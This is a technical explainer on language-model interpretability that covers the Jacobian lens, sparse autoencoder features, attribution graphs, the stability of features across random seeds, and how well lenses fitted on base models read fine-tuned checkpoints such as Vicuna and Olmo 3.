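The Jacobian lens needs no training loop, but computing its matrices takes many backward passes, the calculations that produce gradients in ordinary training. For a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, a full Jacobian takes 4,096 passes per prompt, or about four million for a thousand prompts. Each pass covers all layers and starting positions at once. Smaller samples also work, and Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results did not depend on the number of prompts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for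 general readers, accompanied an open implementation and a demonstration on open models.

Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction at every layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes it out with the learned factors of the final normalisation, collected in a diagonal matrix Γ:

$$d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^\top \, \Gamma^\top u_w$$

Here u_w is the row of W_U for token w. The normalisation divides every token's score by the same length, so the ranking depends only on the dot product of d_ℓ(w) with the activation.

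The top of this ranking is often repetitive, because related words have similar directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also approximate each activation as a sum of a few token directions with non-negative weights. They limit the number of directions because there are more tokens than dimensions, so the same activation could otherwise be written in endless ways. The limit is usually 25, because beyond about that number another token direction typically improves the approximation no more than a random one does. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. The part of an activation in the J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions explain, so a token list leaves most of the activation undescribed.

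### Do the listed concepts affect the answer?

A small share of the variance could still matter a great deal to the output. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging one concept for another inside the model. They put the directions for the two tokens into the columns of a matrix V, measured how much of each the activation contains, and swapped the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

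The pseudoinverse of V, V⁺, recovers how much of each direction the activation contains, even when the directions overlap, and σ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same.

On the spider prompt, the swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the swap changed an intermediate step. Across 50 two-step prompts of this kind, swapping in a random alternative from the same category produced the matching answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A swap between English words also changed an answer that Sonnet gave in Chinese.

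Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This is evidence against the explanation that the first swap changes the answer directly, without affecting an intermediate step. That might happen if the direction for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8", or if "France" and "Paris" shared a general French direction, but then both swaps should work at the same depth.

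They also tested whether the small part of the representation in the J-space accounts for most of the swaps' effect. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average over all concepts, which gave a direction that did not depend on the Jacobian lens. They split this direction into a J-space part, with roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder, then repeated the swaps on 90 prompts.

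| What they swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The token directions | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by recreating the concept in the J-space at a later layer. A separate experiment also suggests this. The team removed the ten most active token directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was likely to output next. When they did this across the widest band of layers, accuracy on the two-step prompts fell to near zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions and on extracting answers from a passage barely fell.

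Arithmetic shows the order of steps in more detail. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 highest at first, then 42 about eight per cent of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers.

Still, many swaps fail. The team tested whether one direction can serve several questions by replacing one country, month, animal or number word with another across sixteen kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China", for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly before the swap. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or its directions for them may not match those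 of the number tokens.

A model can also use information that never appears in the readout, so a concept's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model isn't using it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When it was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

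### One prompt, three readouts

The last column uses the spider prompt to show how the lenses differ at a middle layer. The Jacobian lens's entry is the readout Gurnee and colleagues observed on this prompt, while the other two entries describe how the logit lens and the tuned lens tend to behave on prompts with a hidden step.

| Lens | In place of the later layers | Data for fitting | Readout at a middle layer |
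|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Nothing | None | "spider" at times, less reliably than the Jacobian lens |
| Tuned | A learned matrix and vector | About 66 million tokens | Tends towards "8" |
| Jacobian | The average Jacobian | A hundred to a thousand prompts | "spider" |

In the last several layers, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens closely agree, because little computation remains and J approaches the identity matrix. The logit lens, which needs no fitting, is a reasonable first choice there.

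A toy example shows why the Jacobian lens need not skip ahead to the answer that later layers compute. Suppose an entry x of the activation is 1 for a spider and −1 for an ant, and that later layers turn it into f(x) = (3x − x³)/2, which pushes the answer towards "8" or "6". Since f(1) = 1 and f(−1) = −1, the best straight line through the data has a slope of 1, so a lens fitted to the output would read x as the number of legs. But the derivative of f, 3(1 − x²)/2, is zero at both points, so this route to the answer adds nothing to the average Jacobian. A slightly stronger "spider" signal would not change the number, but it could make the model slightly more likely to say "spider" later on, and the Jacobian would include that effect.

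The two kinds of slope are not always different. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, used a result by the statistician Charles Stein to show that they coincide when the activations follow a Gaussian distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the least-squares slope for predicting f(h) from h, where f(h) is the average final activation over the present and future positions. This is a reason to expect that an average of local slopes, which describe the effects of small changes, can also work as a readout for whole activations. In the toy example, if x were Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average local slope and the least-squares slope would both be zero.

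Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real activations are far from Gaussian, because a few entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues' account allows for this with a formula for the resulting error, but the Gaussian case cannot explain why the Jacobian lens behaves differently from a fitted lens. The difference must come from the non-Gaussian part, as in the toy example, or from the lenses' different targets, which are the next token for the tuned lens and everything that follows for the Jacobian lens.

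### Which directions survive the averaging

Averaging Jacobians across contexts can also hide a direction's effect. Suppose the later layers turn a direction 90 degrees to the left in one context and 90 degrees to the right in another. The effect is full-sized in both contexts, but the average is zero. Ostrow and colleagues point out that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. In four open models, they found that the average Jacobian stretched its main directions by amounts unlike those of individual Jacobians.

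They then worked out what the average keeps. For a direction v of length 1, the size of its effect under the lens splits into three factors:

$$\|Jv\| = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

The factor a is the average size of the effect on the final activations. The other two factors range from 0 to 1: ρ_τ measures how steady the effect is from one later position to the next, and ρ_c measures how similar it is across contexts. A smaller but more consistent effect can therefore score higher than a larger one. For example, a direction with a = 2, ρ_τ = 0.9 and ρ_c = 0.8 scores 1.44, while one with a = 10, ρ_τ = 0.5 and ρ_c = 0.1 scores 0.5.

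None of these factors measures how much activations vary along v. A direction that the lens favours may therefore explain very little of the variance, which fits the figure of at most 10 per cent. The theory also predicts that the lens will pick up the topic of a document more easily than information such as word type, which changes at every token. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens that favour fast-changing information instead.

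In the four open models, the lens's main directions were more consistent than random ones, but the size of their effects was less distinctive. In Qwen3-14B, the directions along which activations vary most had equally large effects from about the fifth direction onwards. The results supported the theory more strongly in small transformers trained on artificial sequences with known hidden states. When the states differed only in how steady their effects were across positions, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every training run at one layer and in all but one at the other. The evidence for full-sized models is more limited because it comes from one fitting dataset and one layer per model. Another limitation is that the theory ranks the main directions of J, while users read token directions, which are mixtures of them.

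Positions also contribute unevenly to the average. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position in a text affects each later one in Qwen3-8B, and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Many of these strong pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones.

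They tried building the lens from only the strongest pairs. With the top 20 per cent, an intended intermediate concept reached the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, compared with 18.7 for the ordinary lens. On the two-step reasoning prompts, however, the average fell from 16.6 to 16.4. The score counts only appearances of the right concept, so it does not show whether wrong concepts also appeared more often. Leaving out the pairs that link a position to itself lowered the average score to 15.0, and using only those pairs gave 17.1, which suggests that present and future positions both contribute.

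### Concepts without a token, and the early layers

All three lenses can only list single tokens, so they may show only a fragment of a word such as "photoperiodism", an example from Barez and colleagues. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe extensions of the Jacobian lens to longer words and phrases. They also found that, in some layers, certain sparse autoencoder features had directions that resembled token directions but affected the next MLP more strongly. This suggests that token directions only approximate the ones the model uses. An imprecise direction causes more problems in an experiment that changes the activation than in one that only reads it, because removing the direction leaves part of the concept in place and disturbs other things.

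In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. Either those layers hold no concepts in a form that could lead to words, or the lens fails to find them. Yan and colleagues' results support the second explanation. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from treating the later layers as linear and the activations as Gaussian were largest far from the output and shrank towards it.

But something in the model also seems to change at about that depth. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with blends of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. They measured this without the lens,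 so errors in the lens cannot have produced the result. Both explanations may be partly right, and a user can't tell from an empty early-layer readout which one applies.

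## Sparse autoencoder features and the tokens they promote

A lens gives one list of tokens for a whole activation, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows a separate list for each feature. This is useful because models appear to represent many more concepts than their activations have entries, so a single entry may mix several unrelated concepts. An SAE therefore learns far more directions than an activation has entries.

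### Splitting one activation

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Its encoder computes an activity level for every feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here h is the activation, f_i the activity of feature i, d_i its decoder direction (usually of length 1), and ĥ the reconstruction. Training makes the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² small over many activations, while a sparsity rule keeps most feature activities at zero. For example, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 8,192 features for activations with 512 entries, and allowed 64, 128 or 256 features to be active at each token.

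The function σ usually enforces the sparsity. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold and passes any value above it unchanged. The older ReLU only sets negative values to zero, so training needs an extra penalty that pushes all activities down.

Suppose the activation is (3.8, 3.4) and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and no bias, the three dot products are 3.8, 3.4 and 5. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the third feature, so the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The error is (0.8, −0.6), whose squared length is 1, or about 4 per cent of the activation's squared length of 26. JumpReLU with thresholds of 4 gives the same result. ReLU with a bias of −4 would keep the same feature but reduce its activity from 5 to 1, making the reconstruction much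 too short.

The encoder and decoder directions of a feature in a trained SAE can differ. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) therefore treats a feature as a pair of directions, an encoder direction that determines when the feature is active and a decoder direction that determines what it adds to the residual stream.

### The direct route to the output

A feature's direct logit effect is W_U d_i, the logits the output head gives when applied directly to the feature's decoder direction d_i. In the earlier examples, the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B. A feature with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) therefore adds 0.6 to A's logit and 0.8 to B's for each unit of activity, or 3 and 4 at an activity of 5.

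As with the Jacobian lens, the final normalisation divides all the scores by the same length, so their ranking does not change. The calculation uses no input text.

But many of these lists make no sense. Liu and Deng counted the features whose top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and had scores that stood out from the rest of the vocabulary. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of features passed on average, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none passed in the early layers and more than half did in the last. These percentages depend on cut-offs they set using one layer per model, but the pattern across layers barely changed when they moved the cut-offs.

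The early layers of Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B probably differ because Gemma ties its embedding and W_U weights and Llama-3.1-8B does not. With tied weights, a direction that represents an input word also gives that word a high score at the output. Llama-3.1-8B's early features align with the embeddings but not with W_U. A clean token list for an early feature in a tied model may therefore contain the word the model has just read rather than one it is about to produce.

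To check the lists against the models' behaviour, Liu and Deng set single features to zero on the prompts that activated them most. They paired each feature that had a coherent list with a control from the same layer, active at the same position, and measured how much removing each feature changed the logit of its own top token. The change was larger for the feature with the coherent list in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for these features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. So when a feature's direct list is coherent, its top token is usually one that the feature affects. The test doesn't show what features without coherent lists do.

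### Effects through the later layers

To measure a feature's total effect, including the part that passes through later layers, researchers change its activity and run the rest of the model. Setting the activity to zero is called ablation, and raising it is a form of steering. The procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe sets the activity to a chosen value α, decodes, and then adds the original reconstruction error back. With a linear decoder this comes to

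$$h' = h + (\alpha - f_i)\, d_i$$

so the rest of the activation, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, stays as it was.

A feature's total effect can differ sharply from its direct effect. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a layer-8 feature in a Gemma-2 model that is active on the word "primary" and whose direct list consists of spellings of that word. When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The later layers used the feature as information about the input. A layer-22 feature with "hair" at the top of its direct list had the effect the list suggests. When they amplified it to a suitable strength, the model wrote fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

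Arad and colleagues turned this contrast into two scores, both based on the top 20 tokens of a feature's direct list. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in the list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the listed token that now ranks highest. With r for its rank, p for its probability and |V| for the vocabulary size, they compute

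$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

and subtract the value of P without the amplification. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature had scores of 0 and 0.81.

They applied both scores to 100 random features per layer in two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. Choosing features by output score also improved steering. On AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the result at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat model from 0.29 to 0.55. LoRA fine-tuning scored 0.60, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.08.

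The output score only checks tokens that are already in the direct list, so a feature that strongly promotes other tokens through later layers gets a low score. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Features chosen this way steered three models about 53 per cent better on average than features chosen by output score. But the change in confidence doesn't show which tokens a feature promotes, so this method is better for finding influential features than for identifying their effects.

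Some features matter mainly because they change where the next layer's attention goes. Liu and Deng used the weights to identify features that should concentrate attention on a few targets, then removed them one at a time. Removing a feature changed the attention it was supposed to control by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a matched control. Such a feature could determine which earlier word a model copies, even if the list of tokens it directly promotes is meaningless.

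### Why a label from activating text can mislead

Researchers produce most published feature labels by collecting the passages in which a feature is most active and asking a language model to summarise what they have in common. Such a label describes when the feature is active. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that is active on sentences about competition in finance and business but promotes words to do with war. Together, the sentences and the promoted words suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who had only the label would not expect this feature to make a model write about war.

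Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well a feature's label describes the text that activates it and the effect of amplifying it on the model's output. In the output test, a judge model received a label and three sets of generated text, and had to pick the set produced by amplifying the labelled feature. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 49 per cent of the time with labels based on activating text and 57 per cent with labels based on the feature's direct effect on the logits. Labels based on activating text were better for predicting which new sentences would activate the feature. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally improved results on both tests.

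The researchers also compared the text-based and token-based labels of 100 features by hand. The two labels were similar in 41 per cent of cases and had no clear relation in 13 per cent. In the rest, the token-based label described a broader concept than the text-based one, or the two described different aspects that made sense together. This sample included only labels that had passed both tests, so mismatches may be more common among features in general.

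Researchers can misinterpret a feature even in arithmetic, where they can check every case. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at first took one feature to represent sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in the text where it was active. Tests on all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 showed that it responded more narrowly, to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. No such complete test exists for features related to refusals or deception.

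A feature's label can score well without describing how the feature affects output, because the usual score measures how well the label predicts the text that activates the feature. Across 90 SAEs for three models, Wang and colleagues found only a weak rank correlation, about 0.30, between this score and success at steering. Among the features that steered best, the correlation fell to about zero. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activity best matches a behaviour are often not the best for producing it.

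Token lists can also help researchers activate "dead" features, which never become active on the text used to label them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for dead features in Gemma-2-2B using the tokens that those features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the dead features in residual-stream SAEs, often with a single token, but only 9 per cent in SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

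### Attribution graphs

Ablation measures a feature's total effect but doesn't show the steps in between. Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace those steps for a single prompt. The method that Ameisen and colleagues developed at Anthropic uses transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. An SAE reconstructs the same activation it takes in, whereas a transcoder takes in the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. In their cross-layer version, a feature at one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones:

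$$\hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} f_k$$

Here m̂_ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ, and f_k holds the activities of the features at layer k. Substituting these predictions for the MLPs' outputs gives a replacement model made of features. By itself, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

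For the graph, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy on one chosen prompt. They add the exact error at every layer and position, and fix the attention patterns and the scale of the normalisation at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output, and the influence of one feature on the next becomes linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

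where the weight w adds up all the paths from the source's decoder to the target's encoder that don't pass through another feature. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold. Besides features, the graph contains the prompt's token embeddings, the errors and the output logits. Since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, the researchers prune the graph, which typically removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and costs about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

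Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". In its graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the first letter of each word. Those lead to features that promote "DAG", which connect to the "DAG" logit. The word features also connect directly to the logit. When the researchers suppressed the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" in the real model, the features that promote a word beginning "DA" also weakened, as expected from the graph.

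The results for arithmetic were less clear. On "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which fits the idea that the model added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have made the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The interventions support the separate paths better than they support any exact account of how the model computes the last digit.

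Changing features in the real model gives better evidence for a graph than the match between the corrected copy's output and the original's, which the correction guarantees. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the copy and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine of about 0.8, but diverged increasingly in the layers after that, so long chains in a graph should be trusted less than short ones.

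The graph also can't show why attention moved information from one position to another, because the attention patterns are fixed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked option B, 1945, when given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open-weight models, and also notes that graphs reveal the steps only partially.

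### What the reconstruction leaves out

An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and a remainder, ε = h − ĥ. Leaving normalisation aside, the scores that the output head gives it split in the same way:

$$W_U h = W_U b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, W_U d_i + W_U \varepsilon$$

In the example above, the one active feature adds 3 to A's score and 4 to B's. The remainder adds 0.8 to A's score and subtracts 0.6 from B's, so the full scores are 3.8 and 3.4. A therefore scores higher than B, although the only active feature gives B the higher score. The remainder, which reverses the order, makes up 4 per cent of the activation's squared length.

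Real remainders are usually larger than that. The best transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* had a normalised error of 11.5 per cent on the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent on Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million features on the latter. In an attribution graph, the errors appear as nodes that affect other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. On one prompt, a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost every node over the scrambled text was an error. Ameisen and colleagues found that features related to refusal were active afterwards but could not trace what had activated them. They think this happened because the prompt was so unlike the transcoder's training text.

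The remainder matters more for some claims than for others. If a researcher changes one feature, adds the remainder back and sees the output change, then the feature's direction caused the change, whatever the remainder holds. A claim that a concept is absent is much weaker, because the dictionary may have no feature for it. Removing a feature may also fail to remove the concept, if part of the concept lies in the remainder or in other features. When unfamiliar text activates few features, the first thing to check is whether the reconstruction error has gone up.

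### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose found a 30 per cent overlap between seeds on Llama 3 8B, the lowest of the figures below. All the figures come from TopK SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights.

| Study | Model | Features in the dictionary | A feature counts if it has a match in | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | one other SAE | 30% |
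| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | one other SAE | 42% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | at least 95% of 95 others | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | both of two others | 64% |

All three studies count two features as a match only if their decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match, and pair each feature with only one counterpart, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They do fit the pattern described earlier, in which overlap drops as dictionary size grows. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

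The sparsity rule also affects how many features are stable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that, with about 60 features active at a time, 81 per cent of features were stable in a ReLU SAE and 52 per cent in a TopK one, although the ReLU SAE explained 83 per cent of the variance and the TopK SAE 89 per cent. Longer training improved stability only up to a point. After ten billion tokens, about 8 per cent of the TopK features still appeared in almost no other run. Allowing more features to be active reduced stability. In an extreme case, Lim and colleagues found that the stable share fell from 64 to 3 per cent when the number of active features rose from 64 to 256. Most features in that dictionary were no longer used, but even among those still in use, only about 16 per cent were stable.

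A feature with a readable label may not recur. In one control, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, but some labels scored well.

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability within a single run. Six simple statistics separated stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Matched features were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches showed almost no correlation. This suggests that crowded features were not just finding chance matches nearby.

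None of these criteria compares the tokens that the features promote. Two directions with a cosine of 0.96 can still rank A and B in opposite order, as the activations (4, 3) and (3, 4) did earlier. Comparing promoted tokens would need its own seed baseline. The figures above may also be too high as a baseline for SAEs trained on different text, because the SAEs within each study were trained on the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes matches easier to find. This matters when comparing SAEs trained before and after fine-tuning.

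### Features that vanish when a prompt grows

The set of active features can also change a great deal within one SAE. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, added up to five adjectives before a noun, for example changing "This is a shovel." to "This is a yellow shovel." In real models, typically 20 to 60 per cent of the features active on the noun disappeared, and the loss grew with the number of adjectives. In artificial data with known features, wide enough SAEs roughly kept the noun's features and added some for the adjectives, as they should if features were a simple list of properties. Text added after the noun can't change the features active on it, because attention only carries information forward.

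The information may remain even when a feature is lost. In the middle layers of a small Gemma 3 model, around 60 per cent of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer. At the noun, about 80 per cent of those had dropped below their threshold, and few had strongly negative values that would suggest active suppression. The count also treats barely active and very strong features alike, so it may overstate how much the activation changed. Bolik and colleagues concluded that neither overlap between directions nor the replacement of general features by more specific ones was enough to explain the losses. TopK SAEs are a special case because they must drop one feature for every new one they add.

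Features that promote a word can depend on context in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders seemed to have even narrower features. An unchanged model can therefore produce the same token through different features on different prompts, so comparisons of features across languages need the paraphrase baseline too.

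## Whether a lens fitted on the base model still reads the fine-tuned one

Early results were encouraging. When Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023, they applied lenses fitted on LLaMA 13B, a base model from Meta, to Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other researchers had made from it by supervised fine-tuning. They combined the maps learned on LLaMA with Vicuna's unembedding. For comparison, they fitted lenses directly on Vicuna, using the same kind of general text.

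On conversations with an AI assistant, there was no significant difference between the reused and the refitted lenses. On general text, the reused lenses were further from Vicuna's final predictions, by at most 0.3 bits per byte of KL divergence. An English token has about four bytes, so that is roughly one bit per token at worst. This is not trivial, but the reused lenses still did much better than the logit lens. Perhaps surprisingly, the loss appeared on general text and not on conversations, which Vicuna was fine-tuned on. The refitted lenses may have had an advantage only on the kind of text they were fitted on.

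Belrose and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning hardly affects the representations a tuned lens uses, so there is less need to fit a new lens. They tested one pair of models and averaged the error over many tokens. That average can be low even if the errors at a few positions are large, and those may be the positions an auditor cares about.

They also applied each layer's lens in Pythia 12B to the other layers. The loss tended to be lower when the two layers' activations were more similar in covariance, the pattern in which their entries vary together (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78). Comparing the covariance of the base and fine-tuned models' activations might also predict how well a lens carries over, and it requires only activations from both models.

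### One lens on four versions of Olmo 3

Dalton's addition experiments used Olmo 3, which had been through more stages of training than Vicuna. Dalton reused a published lens, fitted on 616 passages of general text with 128 tokens each, and applied it to the base model and all three post-trained checkpoints. All four processed the same worked additions, so differences between the readouts can't come from the text.

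The table lists all the ranks at layer 23 of 32 for the 30 selected steps, such as "9 + 1 (carry-over) = 10".

| Checkpoint | Carried digit, own head | Carried digit, base head | Result, own head | Result, base head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| After DPO | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Final | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These are median ranks, where 1 is best. Olmo's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so a rank of 49,591 is about what a random ordering would give. The medians don't depend on a few extreme cases. Before the carried digit, the base head gave a better rank after SFT in 26 of the 30 steps, and in all 30 at both later stages. Before the result, the two heads tied in most cases, and the base head gave a worse rank in only one of 90.

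The final checkpoint's head works, since it can produce correct additions when used with the layers that normally feed it. Training keeps the head matched to the activations from those layers, but nothing keeps it matched to the output of a lens that replaces those layers with an average from the base model.

A small change in the head can change which token the lens ranks first. Leaving normalisation aside, suppose the lens's output is (3, 1, 100), and the base head's rows are (1, 0, 0) for the digit and (0, 1, 0) for another token. The digit scores 3 and the other token scores 1. If fine-tuning changes the rows to (1, 0, −0.01) and (0, 1, 0.02), the digit scores 2 and the other token scores 3. The fine-tuned model's own predictions need not get worse, because its later layers may bring the third entry close to zero before the head is applied.

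We don't know whether something like this happened in Olmo. Dalton swapped the final normalisation and W_U together, so either could be responsible. Swapping them separately would help, as would comparing the lens's output with the activations the head normally receives. Any explanation also has to account for the good ranks just before the result, where the same lens and the same heads worked.

The Vicuna and Olmo results don't necessarily conflict. Both tests combined a map fitted on the base model with the fine-tuned model's output head, but Vicuna had only had supervised fine-tuning, and its test averaged over ordinary text. In Olmo, the worst ranks appeared after preference training, and at only one of the two places Dalton checked.

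### Did the activations change too?

With the base head, the carried digit's median rank barely changed between the three post-trained checkpoints, although the activations did change. Dalton compared the activations at layers 7, 15 and 23 and found the largest differences at layer 23, just before the carried digit. The differences were much larger between SFT and DPO than between DPO and the final checkpoint. Most of the change must have been in directions that hardly affect how the base lens and head rank the digit.

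Probabilities can show drift that ranks don't. In the step "6 + 8 + 1 = 15", Dalton used the base model's lens and head to read all four checkpoints just before the result. At every checkpoint, 14, the subtotal without the carry, ranked above 15. But the probability of 14 fell from 37 per cent in the base model to 10 per cent after SFT and 3 per cent after DPO, where it stayed. The probability of 15 fell from 7.5 to about 1 per cent, so most of the probability on the two numbers moved to other tokens. Because the lens and head were the same each time, the change must come from the activations.

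In this example, the lens ranked 14 above 15 even for the base model it was fitted on, so a wrong top token does not necessarily mean the lens is stale. Similarly, just before the carried digit in "8 + 1 (carry) = 9", the lens's top five tokens for the final checkpoint were all forms of the word "carry", while the digit 1 was at rank 82. A search for the digit among the top ten would have missed it, but a person reading the list would have understood that the position was about carrying.

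The later layers are harder to test because Dalton didn't fit a second lens, but one of Dalton's activation-patching experiments gives some indirect evidence. Dalton ran one checkpoint's lower layers on a problem with the opposite carry, copied the activations at eight tokens into another checkpoint at layer 27, and let that checkpoint's upper layers finish the computation. As a control, Dalton copied activations across checkpoints without changing the problem. If post-training had changed how the model stores the carry, each checkpoint's upper layers should respond better to activations from its own lower layers.

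That didn't happen on 15 pairs of naturally written solutions. The numbers below show how far the copied activations shifted the log-probability towards the digit that the opposite carry implies. A shift of 0.3 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.35.

| Activations from | Upper layers from SFT | Upper layers from the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Final checkpoint | 0.21 | 0.27 |

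The advantage of matching lower and upper layers was −0.025 nats, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.084 to 0.030. This is consistent with the upper layers still reading the carry in the same way, but the evidence is weak. On the 64 test pairs mentioned earlier, the copied activations had almost no effect even within a single checkpoint, and Dalton treats the results from the 15 pairs as exploratory. The experiment also excluded the base model and tested only the last few layers.

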